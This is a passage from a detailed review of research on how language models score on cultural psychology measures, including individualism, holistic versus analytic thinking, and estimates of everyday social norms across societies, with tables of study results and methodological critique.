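| GPT-4o | 87 | 216 | 186 | 115 | 122 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 223 | 213 | 164 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 299 | 234 | 177 | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 | 245 | 196 | 171 | 222 |

When the prompt named no country, only GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States when prompted in English, and only GPT-4.1 was when prompted in Chinese. Switching from English to Chinese reduced the average distance to China from 225 to 191. Naming China in an English prompt reduced it more, to 158. Doing both reduced it only to 177.

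The effect of language varied widely around the average. When tested in Chinese, GPT-4.1 moved 151 points closer to China's scores, while GPT-4 moved 100 points further away. GPT-4.1's shift came more from power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, than from individualism. Its power distance score rose from 11 to 93.

Naming China in an English prompt lowered all six models' individualism scores, by 17.5 to 91 points. Switching only the language to Chinese lowered the scores of four models and raised those of two, including GPT-4o, whose score rose from 60.5 to 93.75. That increase is hard to explain if Chinese prompts give models access to a Chinese set of values.

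DeepSeek-V3 gave the oddest result. It scored 10 on individualism when told in English to answer as an average person from China, but 97 when told the same thing in Chinese. Its answers to the Chinese prompt were also only 63 points from the United States across the six dimensions, the smallest distance to that country in any of the study's 36 conditions. The model probably hasn't learned from Chinese text that Chinese people are more individualist than Americans. The translation may be part of the problem, since the Chinese questions switch between the formal and informal words for "you" from one item to the next. The study can't establish the cause because it has only 20 answers per condition and no second translation to compare.

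With English prompts, all six models' default individualism scores were closer to their own American scores than to their own Chinese scores. With Chinese prompts, this was true only of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The defaults of GPT-4.1 and both DeepSeek models were closer to their own Chinese scores, and GPT-4 scored the same for both nationalities. The models' "average person" may be less American when the prompt is in Chinese, even where the total distance to the published Chinese scores remains large.

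### Agreeing with both sides

Questionnaires that ask for agreement need no arbitrary constant, but they are vulnerable to agreement bias, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, gave the Singelis scale to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each. They compared the averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, with those of 382 people in earlier research:

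| | Independent | Interdependent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.73 | 4.81 | −0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.98 | 5.85 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.32 | 4.95 | 0.37 |

GPT-3.5 answered "strongly agree" to nearly every statement measuring independence. Taken at face value, its answers were both more independent and more interdependent than people's. This is possible under Singelis's theory, but agreement bias is a simpler explanation.

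If the bias adds the same amount to both scores, subtracting one from the other should remove it. Both models still lean towards independence after the subtraction. GPT-3.5's lean is 1.13 but could be larger, because the model had almost no room to score higher on the independent statements. GPT-4's lean is small, about half the standard deviation of human scores, which is roughly 0.75 on either scale.

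Jin and colleagues conclude that neither model leaned clearly towards the East or the West on this scale. But their comparison could hardly have shown such a lean, because they had one human average for each kind of self rather than separate averages for Western and East Asian participants.

A longer questionnaire, INDCOL, divides individualism and collectivism into two types each. Horizontal individualism means wanting to be unique and self-reliant ("I am a unique individual"), while vertical individualism means competing for status ("Competition is the law of nature"). Horizontal collectivism means valuing harmony among equals, while vertical collectivism means valuing duty and obedience to the group's authorities. Each of the four types has eight statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 5.

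In *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI*, Tang, Zeng and Dong (2025) gave INDCOL to 11 models. They rescaled the totals so that the maximum is 100 and a neutral answer to every statement gives 60. I and C below stand for individualism and collectivism.

| Model | Company's or developer's country | I | C | I − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | US | 80 | 73 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | US | 75 | 66 | 9 |
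| GPT-4o mini | US | 68 | 85 | −18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | US | 66 | 58 | 9 |
| Vicuna-7B | US | 55 | 58 | −3 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | China | 74 | 60 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 | China | 71 | 63 | 9 |
| Moonshot-v1 | China | 73 | 78 | −5 |
| GLM-4-9B | China | 65 | 48 | 18 |

Six of the seven proprietary models scored above neutral on both individualism and collectivism. The seventh, ERNIE 3.5, scored exactly neutral on collectivism. Agreement bias would produce this pattern too. But the pattern is weaker in the small open models, and Mistral-7B scored below neutral on both.

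All 11 models scored higher on horizontal individualism (uniqueness and self-reliance) than on vertical individualism (competition). GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 34 out of 40 on the first and 20 on the second. This gap is harder to attribute to agreement bias, because both sets of statements favour the individual and the models still agreed more with one of them. The preference need not come from any national culture, since a polite assistant might be expected to endorse being oneself more readily than beating others.

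Some of these scores are unstable. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-4o's answers to the individual statements correlated at .97 with its earlier ones, but GLM-4-9B's correlated at only .27. GLM-4-9B's lean towards individualism, the largest in the table, is therefore weak evidence about its values.

### Completing "I am"

The "I am" task avoids agreement bias because it offers no statements to agree with. When Atari and colleagues used it in *Which Humans?*, GPT completed the phrase mostly with personal attributes, as people in Western samples do. The prompt asked about "an average person", so this is evidence that GPT represented people in general as Westerners. It doesn't show how the model would describe itself.

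Luo, Du and Qiu (2024), in *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being someone from each of 73 countries and to write ten statements beginning "I am…". They ran the prompt 12 times per country with GPT-3.5 and five times with GPT-4, then used GPT-4 to identify the statements that described the person by social roles, relationships or group membership.

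Simulated people from more individualist countries tended to produce fewer social statements, as real people do. The share of social statements correlated with Hofstede's individualism score at −.35 for GPT-3.5 and −.37 for GPT-4. The correlation was stronger, at −.52, when human coders rated GPT-4's statements, but that still leaves almost three quarters of the variation between countries unexplained.

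Luo and colleagues see this as early evidence that the models capture cultural differences in the self. The models got the broad direction right, but the study compared the simulated statements with country scores for individualism, not with statements that people in the 73 countries wrote. A model could produce the correlation while writing things that hardly anyone in those countries would say.

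The examples make stereotyping a serious concern. GPT-4's Australian persona was "a fan of Vegemite sandwiches" and its Swiss persona loved yodeling, but few people would mention these things when asked who they are. Stereotypes can also distort the coding. The Australian persona valued "mateship and camaraderie", which counted as a social statement even though Australia is among the most individualist countries on Hofstede's index.

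### Do Chinese models differ from American ones?

So far, the evidence mostly suggests that Chinese and American models score alike. Luther and Brown found that, in English, DeepSeek's two models were as close to the United States as GPT-5 was, and closer than GPT-4 or GPT-4.1. None of the six prompts brought either DeepSeek model closer to China than to the United States. On INDCOL, the four Chinese models leaned towards individualism by an average of 9 points and the six American ones by an average of 2. This is the opposite of what one would expect from national culture, but with so few models the gap could easily be due to chance.

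The World Values Survey studies also found Chinese and American models in similar positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Zhou and colleagues reported a weaker match with Western countries for Qwen, but BLOOM, which is not a Chinese model, scored about as low, so something other than national origin can produce this result.

A more suggestive difference appeared when the INDCOL study had the models play people of different nationalities. Five of the six American models gave Americans a higher score than Chinese people for horizontal individualism, while three of the four Chinese models did the reverse. Qwen2.5, for example, gave Chinese people 88 and Americans 75. Models from the two countries may differ somewhat in which nationality they portray as more unique and self-reliant, even if their default answers are alike. But several of the gaps were 5 points or less, and with only ten models,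 the split could be due to chance.

The models agreed more about vertical collectivism, which concerns authority. Nine of the 11 scored Chinese people higher than Americans, and the other two scored them the same. Tang and colleagues report that the models typically score Westerners higher on horizontal individualism and lower on vertical collectivism. For the United States and China, only the vertical collectivism pattern is well supported, since the horizontal individualism pattern appears in just six of the 11 models.

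Luther and Brown conclude that a model's scores reflect its training data and not its country of origin. Their results support the claim about country better than the claim about training data, because they did not examine or vary any model's training data. Post-training could also make models from different countries score alike if their developers reward similar answers.

Models from the same country, or even the same company, often differ by more than the average difference between the two countries. By default, GPT-5 scored 33 points higher on Hofstede's individualism scale than GPT-4, and 52 points higher than Claude Opus 4. On INDCOL, GPT-4o leaned towards individualism by 9 points, while GPT-4o mini leaned towards collectivism by 18.

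## Do models reason analytically or holistically?

Psychologists expect people with an independent self to think analytically. In *Culture and systems of thought* (2001), Richard Nisbett and colleagues suggested that analytic and holistic thinking grew out of different social systems. If language models combined traits as people are expected to, a model that leans towards individualism would also sort things by category. Two studies from 2023 tested early GPT models and got opposite results. In one, GPT paired items much as people in the Netherlands do. In the other, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more holistic than people in most Chinese provinces.

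### Train, bus, tracks

Atari and colleagues gave GPT the triad task as text, asking which two of the three things in each of 20 triads were "most closely related". They ran the prompt 1,100 times because early trials suggested that some replies would be unusable. They then compared GPT's average with those of 31 human populations. Thirty of the populations had taken an identical version of the task, while researchers had interviewed the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, individually with a similar version. GPT came closest to people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

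In the triad of train, bus and tracks, the analytic choice is to pair train with bus because both are vehicles, and it counts as 0. The holistic choice is to pair train with tracks because trains run on them, and it counts as 1. A person's score is the share of triads in which they make the holistic choice.

A model answers each triad many times, so each triad's score is the fraction of answers that are relational instead of a 0 or 1. Suppose a model makes the relational choice 30% of the time for train, bus and tracks; 10% for cow, chicken and grass; and 80% for shampoo, hair and beard. Its overall score is (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.80) ÷ 3 = 0.40. Without the shampoo triad, it would be 0.20. More runs make each fraction more precise, but the overall score still depends on which triads are included.

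The choice of triads matters for people too. In *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues gave 84 triads to 70 Americans and 88 Italians. Participants largely agreed on which triads called for a relational answer. The reliability of the differences between triads was 0.92 to 0.96, on an index that runs to 1. Each person's choices were much less consistent from one triad to the next, at 0.29 to 0.37. A score of 0.40 therefore means little unless the people in the comparison saw the same triads.

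### ChatGPT as a holistic thinker

In addition to the Singelis scale, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a triad task and two questionnaires about holistic thinking. The Analysis-Holism Scale (AHS) has 24 statements, six on each of four topics: whether to attend to the whole or the parts, whether events have interacting causes or stem from a person's character, whether change is cyclical or linear, and whether contradictions are acceptable. The Dialectical Self Scale measures dialectical thinking, including tolerance of contradiction, in people's views of themselves. Answers on both questionnaires range from 1 to 7, and higher scores indicate more holistic thinking.

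| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis-Holism Scale | 4.87 | 5.35 | 5.01 |
| Dialectical Self Scale | 4.00 | 4.59 | 3.97 |
| Share of relational pairs (triads) | no matching norm | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Both models scored significantly above the human norm of 702 people on the AHS. But a model's average varies very little between runs, so even a small difference from people will be statistically significant. GPT-4 scored 0.14 above the norm, which is less than a third of the human standard deviation. If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 would rank above about 61% of people and GPT-3.5 above about 84%.

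*Effects of Cognitive Style and Evaluation Context on Hedonic and Sensory Perception*, a study of how people judge café latte, cites earlier research in which people classed as holistic averaged 5.46 on the AHS and those classed as analytic averaged 4.63. GPT-3.5's score is close to the holistic average, and GPT-4's is almost exactly halfway between the two.

On the Dialectical Self Scale, only GPT-3.5 scored clearly above the norm. GPT-4's score of 3.97 is similar to a human score, but 4 is the midpoint of the answer scale, so a model that avoided taking sides would score about the same.

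The triad scores are the most striking result. Ten of the 20 triads were fillers, so scores of 0.87 and 0.85 mean that each model typically made eight or nine relational choices out of the ten that counted. Jin and colleagues had no fixed norm for these triads. They instead compared the scores with published data from Chinese provinces and found that both models scored above the average for most provinces.

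They repeated the tests at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's replies are) and with three other sets of prompts, and report that the findings held throughout. They describe the second check as changing the "prompting language", but their procedure refers to paraphrasing, so it probably tested rewording, not translation. They ran this check at temperature 0, where all ten repetitions give the same answer, so it amounts to three more wordings for each model.

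Jin and colleagues suggest that the models' holistic thinking may come from how they work, since an LLM predicts each word from the whole context and finds patterns across its data. This explanation is weak because the GPT model that paired things as the Dutch do works the same way, and a program that takes in a whole sentence can still pair a train with a bus.

### Endorsing holism and sorting by category

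If both studies are right about their own models, the questionnaire and the task might measure different things. A person can believe that everything is connected and still say that hair goes with beard, because the general belief doesn't commit them to a particular pair.

The same is true of a model. Its answer to a statement on the AHS depends on how people write about such ideas, and perhaps on post-training that rewards balanced opinions. "Events have many causes" sounds more reasonable than "events have one cause", whatever the reader's culture. The triad task has no reasonable-sounding opinion to endorse, so the answer depends on the associations between three words and on how the model interprets "most closely related". Agreement bias could also raise the AHS score, to the extent that agreeing with the statements counts as holistic, without affecting the choice of pairs.

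In people, questionnaire scores are only weakly linked to task performance. Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023), in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, cite several studies that found no association. But *Analytic and Holistic Thinkers*, a study of heart rate during cognitive tasks, reports that the psychologists who devised the AHS showed that its scores correlate with performance on such tasks. Lacko and colleagues describe the AHS's association with the categorization task as weak.

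They also tested the AHS on Czech volunteers, as part of a study with 392 participants. Cronbach's alpha for the four topics ranged from .24 to .50, far below the usual .70 threshold, and they dropped the scale from their main analysis. A statistical model that allowed for answering habits fitted the data better than the intended model, though still poorly. So agreement bias and similar habits may affect human scores as well.

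Lacko and colleagues found little agreement among the four visual tests they kept, which included finding a shape hidden in a larger figure and naming a large numeral made up of small ones. After they used a statistical model to separate processing speed from other influences on reaction time, scores that should have reflected the same thinking style correlated at only about .09 across tests. They did not include the triad task, but their results make it doubtful that "holistic" names a single trait in individuals, even if national averages differ. A model that scored as holistic on one measure and analytic on another would not be unusual by human standards.

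But this can't explain why the two GPT studies got conflicting results on the triad task. The models that Jin and colleagues tested chose relational pairs on that task and were also holistic on the AHS.

### Textbook answers

The triad task is well known, and descriptions of it often include the typical answers. For example, *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?*, a study of migration and psychology, explains that Westerners typically group cow with chicken, while East Asians typically group cow with grass. A model trained on many such passages might reproduce these answers.

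However, these passages contain two answers, each tied to a population. A model could learn from them how to answer when playing a Chinese person, but not which answer to give when the prompt doesn't specify anyone. Familiarity with the task therefore explains results with country prompts better than it explains a default profile.

*A Multi-Factor Evaluation of Fidelity in LLM-Based Cross-Cultural Surrogates* tested country simulations directly by comparing eight set-ups. Each set-up simulated 100 American and 100 Chinese participants on a version of the task and repeated this 30 times. The set-ups varied in whether the prompt dealt with participants individually or asked for a distribution of them, whether the models were general-purpose or culturally aligned, and whether they used one model or several.

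Five of the eight reproduced the known contrast between the two countries, and one came close to its actual size. Asking for a distribution and using culturally aligned models both helped. Combining different models made the results more reliable but shrank the contrast.

If models only had to recall a textbook finding, one would expect more than five successes. But those successes could still reflect recall, since the study chose this task because the human result is so well established. A better test would use both familiar triads and ones that have never appeared in print, and check whether the contrast holds for the new ones too.

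Recall of published answers also does little to explain the conflict over the default. If those answers pushed GPT towards grouping by category in one study, they should have done the same in the other. The two teams may have used different triads, some better known than others, but that is a guess.

### Different human groups

The studies also used different human comparison groups. One compared its models with people from 31 populations, mostly visitors to a research website, and the other compared its models with Chinese provinces.

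A country's average can depend on who volunteers. Scientific American's *Liberals Are from Mars, Conservatives Are from Venus* describes a study of 218 people in which liberals tended to pair things from the same category, such as a panda and a monkey, while conservatives tended to pair things with a functional link, such as a monkey and a banana. Pairing by category is the analytic choice, so if a website attracts mostly liberals, national averages calculated from its visitors' answers will be too analytic.

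The format of the task can also shift scores. Carstensen and colleagues found that Italians were somewhat less likely to choose relational pairs when they saw words instead of pictures, but Americans showed no reliable difference. They also describe an earlier experiment in which adults who saw pictures alongside the words preferred relational pairs, which the experimenters had not predicted. So choosing mostly relational pairs is not, on its own, a sign of East Asian thinking.

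All this makes "like the Dutch" and "more holistic than most Chinese provinces" less precise than they sound. But the human comparison groups probably can't explain the whole conflict between the two studies. If GPT had made the same choices in both, Dutch website visitors would have to be about as holistic as people in the more holistic Chinese provinces, which would contradict most research on human thinking styles.

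More likely, the models really chose differently, or the two sets of triads were not comparable. The studies may have used different versions of GPT. Prompt wording may also have mattered, although Jin and colleagues found similar results with all four of their prompts. Giving both sets of triads to the same model, with both studies' prompts, would do much to settle the question.

### Newer models

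There are many studies of models' values but few of thinking style in newer models. The AHS results above are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) tested eight later models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on items adapted from cultural psychology scales, mainly to compare English with Chinese.

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o made more relational choices on triads than the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 (8.10 against 6.04 on their relational-minus-categorical score). This result fits better with the holistic GPT models of 2023 than with the Dutch-like one. It is also the opposite of what one would expect from the models' countries of origin.

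The most detailed evidence on attention to context comes from image captions. Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, had models describe 5,000 photographs from a standard collection, in English or Japanese. GPT-4o then judged whether each caption began with the main object, which counted as analytic, or with the background, which counted as holistic. They put human captions through the same test. These are the results when the judge had seen three examples of each kind:

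| Captions | Language | Background first |
|---|---|---|
| People | English | 12.3% |
| Professional translation of human captions | Japanese | 27.5% |
| Machine translation of human captions | Japanese | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | English | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | Japanese | 28.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | English | 13.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Japanese | 21.1% |
| VILA-JP 14B | Japanese | 16.9% |

By this measure, all the models were mostly analytic in both languages. GPT-4o was more holistic in Japanese, but so were the human-written English captions after machine translation. Translation alone added about 15 percentage points, more than the 9-point gap between GPT-4o's English and Japanese captions. Sabir and colleagues accept that word order plays a role. It could explain the entire difference between GPT-4o's captions in the two languages, since a Japanese sentence may naturally mention the beach before the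 motorcycle even if the writer paid equal attention to both.

VILA-JP, a model built for Japanese, was less holistic than GPT-4o in Japanese and slightly less holistic than GPT-4o in English. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn a Japanese way of seeing from Japanese training data.

The GPT-4o judge was not very reliable either. When three native Japanese speakers rated captions for 200 of the images, they counted 17.8% of GPT-4o's Japanese captions as holistic, while the judge counted 29%. When the judge was given five random examples instead of six balanced ones, it no longer rated Gemma 3's Japanese captions as holistic more often than its English ones.

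The choice of photographs made more difference than the language. On 1,000 photographs from Japan, GPT-4o began with the background in 57.6% of its English captions and 73.4% of its Japanese ones. Sabir and colleagues attribute the effect of the photographs to their cultural content. But they had filtered the standard collection to keep only photographs with clearly detectable objects, which would favour captions that start with an object. The Japanese photographs were selected differently, so they may have contained more scenery.

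## Do models know which societies are strict about everyday behaviour?

In people, the strictness of social norms (tightness) is only loosely related to individualism, so measuring it gives a further test of whether a model has one profile. How strictly a model judges behaviour when the prompt names no country is a separate question from whether it can tell strict societies from lenient ones. A lenient model could still accurately predict what people in a strict society would disapprove of.

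Researchers have tested whether models know which societies are strict much more thoroughly than how strict models are by default, and mostly without Gelfand's tightness scale. Of the two studies most relevant to strictness in models, one used people's answers to the scale's six statements as a background variable, and the other used her theory to interpret its results. Neither study gave the statements to a model. They would be an odd test of a default profile anyway, because they refer to "this country" and a model has no country unless the prompt names one.

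### Customs against preferences

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) comes closest to measuring default strictness. In its scenarios, a local custom conflicts with what someone wants to do. For example, a dinner guest in India would like to start eating while the food is hot, but guests there are expected to wait for the host. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. Varying the age, gender and nationality of the people involved produced 318,720 items.

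Mistral-7B almost always followed the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Small models from DeepSeek and Qwen mostly did the same. Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often, and OLMo-2-7B fell in between. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to allow preferences, but made Mistral and DeepSeek stricter. Language models therefore don't seem to share a default level of strictness.

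The models were also more willing to set a custom aside in scenarios set in Western and Latin American countries than in South Asian, East Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Llama was most permissive about Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and strictest about Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Borah and colleagues note that this pattern roughly matches the theory of tight and loose cultures, but warn that the models may be repeating stereotypes.

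Another problem with reading this as knowledge of tightness is that each country came with its own customs. Going out with uncovered hair in Afghanistan is a more serious breach than leaving a small tip in an American restaurant, so a model might be responding to the custom rather than the country. The visitor's nationality is a cleaner test because it varied within the same setting. Western visitors got more leeway than Middle Eastern or South Asian ones, which the choice of customs can't explain.

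Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 scenarios. GPT-5.4-mini and Llama were the two most permissive models in the main test, but on the same survey questions they were somewhat stricter than people, choosing the custom more often. The participants disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country, which suggests that a single "Indian norm" or "American norm" is partly an outsider's simplification.

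### What 90 societies consider appropriate

Testing whether a model can identify which societies are strict requires ratings of the same behaviours from many places. The Global Study of Everyday Norms collected such ratings in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and eating, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a party. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers coded from −2.5 to 2.5. A society's average for one combination is typically based on about 54 ratings.

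According to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), ratings of how appropriate everyday behaviour is varied more between situations than between cultures. For example, people everywhere consider it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but fine while walking down the street.

The remaining differences between societies depend on the type of behaviour as well as on overall strictness. The survey also measured how much weight people give to care and liberty compared with loyalty, authority and purity. This weight was lowest in Ethiopia and highest in Sweden. Societies that favour care and liberty were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people regard as vulgar, but relatively less permissive about behaviour they regard as inconsiderate. A model that simply treated Sweden as lenient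 and Ethiopia as strict would misjudge some behaviours.

### Estimating American norms

Before comparing societies, the same research group tested models on the United States alone. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) took 555 scenarios that 555 Americans had rated from 0 to 9 and asked models to estimate each scenario's average rating. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the real averages, and GPT-5's for 91%.

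GPT-4.5's estimates missed the average by 0.68 points, less than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. The participants could only give whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates. After rounding, GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than 99.6% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7%, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to people because the models estimated an average, while the participants gave their own judgments. A participant who honestly reported an unusual view therefore counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are largely reporting what they think the shared standard is. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, largely resolves the fairness problem. Its 320 participants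 estimated American norms, as the models did, and all six models together still clearly outperformed the average person.

The models also tend to make similar mistakes. Americans gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, perhaps because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was even lower. Across all scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at .29 to .60. Averaging several models' estimates therefore improves accuracy little, whereas averaging people's estimates improves it a lot because people make different mistakes. Agreement between models, which might suggest a single profile, can thus come from shared errors.

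### Two ways to get cultural differences wrong

A model can describe American norms accurately and still be wrong about how they differ from Turkish or Japanese ones. Eriksson and colleagues tested this in 2026 by asking GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of each of the 150 scenarios in each of the 90 societies. They explored GPT-5's answers first, then registered two predictions before testing the other three models, and both predictions held in all three.

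The first measure, compression, is the spread between societies in a model's estimates divided by the spread in the survey. A value below 1 means the model makes societies look too alike. The second measure is the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, calculated for each scenario and then averaged. It shows whether the model identifies which societies accept a behaviour more.

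A model can fail on either measure without failing on the other. In this invented example, people in four societies rate one behaviour and three models estimate the results:

| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Society B | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| Society C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Society D | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
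| Compression | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | | 1 | 0 | .2 |

Model 1 puts the societies in the right order but halves the differences. Model 2 has exactly the right amount of variation but assigns it to the wrong societies. Model 3 makes both mistakes, and the four real models were most like it:

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Average offset |
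|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 | −0.44 |

All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Their estimates also correlated only weakly with how strict each society was about a given behaviour. Sampling noise in the survey explains little of either result. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues still found compression of 0.47 to 0.54 and correlations of .26 to .40.

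The correlation within a society compares a model's estimates with the survey results across the 150 scenarios in that society. It is high because estimates that reflect only the difference between solemn occasions like funerals and relaxed ones like parties will match the survey well almost anywhere. This is why models can estimate American norms so accurately and still capture little of how norms differ between countries.

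Within a society, the models' estimates varied 33% to 58% more across scenarios than the survey averages did. The models exaggerated the differences between scenarios but understated those between societies, so the understatement wasn't simply a result of avoiding extreme numbers.

The offset is a third kind of error, which affects neither compression nor correlation. It was negative for all four models, meaning that they estimated people to be stricter than they were. For GPT-5.4, the gap was 0.64 points on a scale that spans five points. The offset describes the models' estimates of other people, not their own strictness.

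The finding that models beat most Americans also doesn't hold in every country. In the average society, Claude's estimates were closer to the survey averages than 82% of respondents' own ratings were, but for GPT-5.4 the figure was 46%. GPT-5.4's figure ranged from 2% in one society to 92% in another.

Changing the prompt made little difference to compression. Eriksson and colleagues tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society and, separately, using a scale from 0 to 100. Compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 on the 30 scenarios in this check.

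Models compress some kinds of cultural difference less than this. Daryani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash spread countries along the two value axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map about as widely as the survey did. Those models are newer and the task was different, but the contrast is plausible because people write much more about religion and homosexuality in different countries than about whether it is acceptable to read a newspaper at work.

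### Why kissing is easier than talking

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order of difficulty was nearly the same for the other models, with correlations of .79 to .90 between any two models.

The models were better at estimating how acceptance of a behaviour varied between societies when more people associated disapproval of it with vulgarity. The survey had asked people whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly consider it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. After controlling for the amount of disagreement between societies, Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of .48 to .54 between how often people chose "vulgar" and the models' accuracy. The link therefore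 isn't explained just by societies differing more about behaviours such as kissing, which gives a model more to detect. Neither of the other two concerns predicted accuracy nearly as well.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences about vulgar behaviour more openly in text, so models have more to learn from. The 2025 survey offers another possible reason. Whether people regard a behaviour as vulgar depends mostly on the behaviour itself, which leaves only 9% of the variation unexplained, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. A model that has learned that a society disapproves of public kissing can apply this to the bus, the park and the restaurant, but it would have to learn the society's view of talking separately for each setting.

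Neither explanation is certain, since there were only 15 behaviours and people often find only a few of them vulgar. But the link does not depend on kissing alone. For GPT-5, it stayed at .46 or above whichever one behaviour the researchers removed.

Differences in norms are predictable in principle. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, predicted 76% of the variance in norms for 19 contentious behaviours in 42 societies from the type of moral concern each behaviour raises and each society's sensitivity to that concern. That figure probably includes the large differences between behaviours, so it is not directly comparable with the models' low correlations across societies. But it suggests that the models' errors aren't due to cultural differences being random.

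### Are strict societies harder to estimate?

In the supplement to their study, Eriksson and colleagues found no tendency for models to do worse in tight societies, though one might expect it because most of the text models learn from probably comes from elsewhere. They measured how well a model reproduced each society's departures from the world average, then compared this accuracy with how tight people considered their own society.

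All four models were slightly more accurate in tighter societies. The association was clearest for Gemini (.29) and GPT-5 (.24), and too weak to distinguish from chance for the other two. It shrank when the researchers adjusted for the shares of students and women in the samples, and no longer differed reliably from zero for any model. The same happened when they compared societies within the same broad region. Tightness scores from Gelfand's original survey, available for 26 of the societies, did not reliably predict accuracy either. Tightness is therefore of little use for predicting where the models will go wrong. We also can't infer from these results how a model would answer the tightness scale.

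After the researchers removed each society's overall offset, the models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between development and error of −.52 to −.77. Most of this advantage, and for some models all of it, disappeared once the researchers accounted for two features that make estimation easier. More developed societies tend to have more typical norms and larger differences between their most and least acceptable behaviours.

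The models were no better at capturing what makes each society distinctive in the West than elsewhere. For each model, Eriksson and colleagues estimated how much of a society's departure from the world average appeared in the model's estimates. The share was 29% in Western societies and 44% in Asian ones for Gemini, and 25% and 38% for GPT-5. The models' errors are smaller in the West partly because Western norms are easier to estimate, so smaller errors don't show that the models know Western societies better.

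Models also had trouble estimating how norms had changed. For 26 societies, the researchers compared the new survey with Gelfand's from 2000 to 2003, and asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. People had generally become more accepting of crying and headphones but less accepting of flirting and arguing. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have given the right direction for 56% of scenarios. Only Gemini did better, at 65%, while the other three scored between 46% and 52%. The two surveys sampled different people, so some of the measured change may not be real.

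### The problem of student samples

The models may know how norms differ between countries, and their estimates may not match the survey because its respondents were mostly students, with an average age of 28. A model asked about "people from Brazil" may reasonably estimate the views of Brazilians in general, which could differ from those of the people surveyed.

Eriksson and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 about university students in each society instead. Its estimates changed noticeably but hardly became more accurate. Across 54 societies, their average correlation with the students' real ratings was .30, compared with .28 for the original estimates. Small samples don't explain the low correlations either, since dropping every average based on fewer than 20 ratings raised them by .02 at most.

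These checks show that GPT-5 estimated students' norms poorly, but they don't show how well it would estimate the norms of older or rural people, whom the survey barely reached. If differences between countries are more visible in those groups and more written about, the models might score better against a representative survey. No equally broad representative survey of everyday norms exists.

### Asking in the local language

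English prompts may also have put the models at a disadvantage, since the survey itself used local languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's own translations of the scenarios. This improved matters modestly. The average correlation across societies rose by .04 to .12, and compression moved closer to 1:

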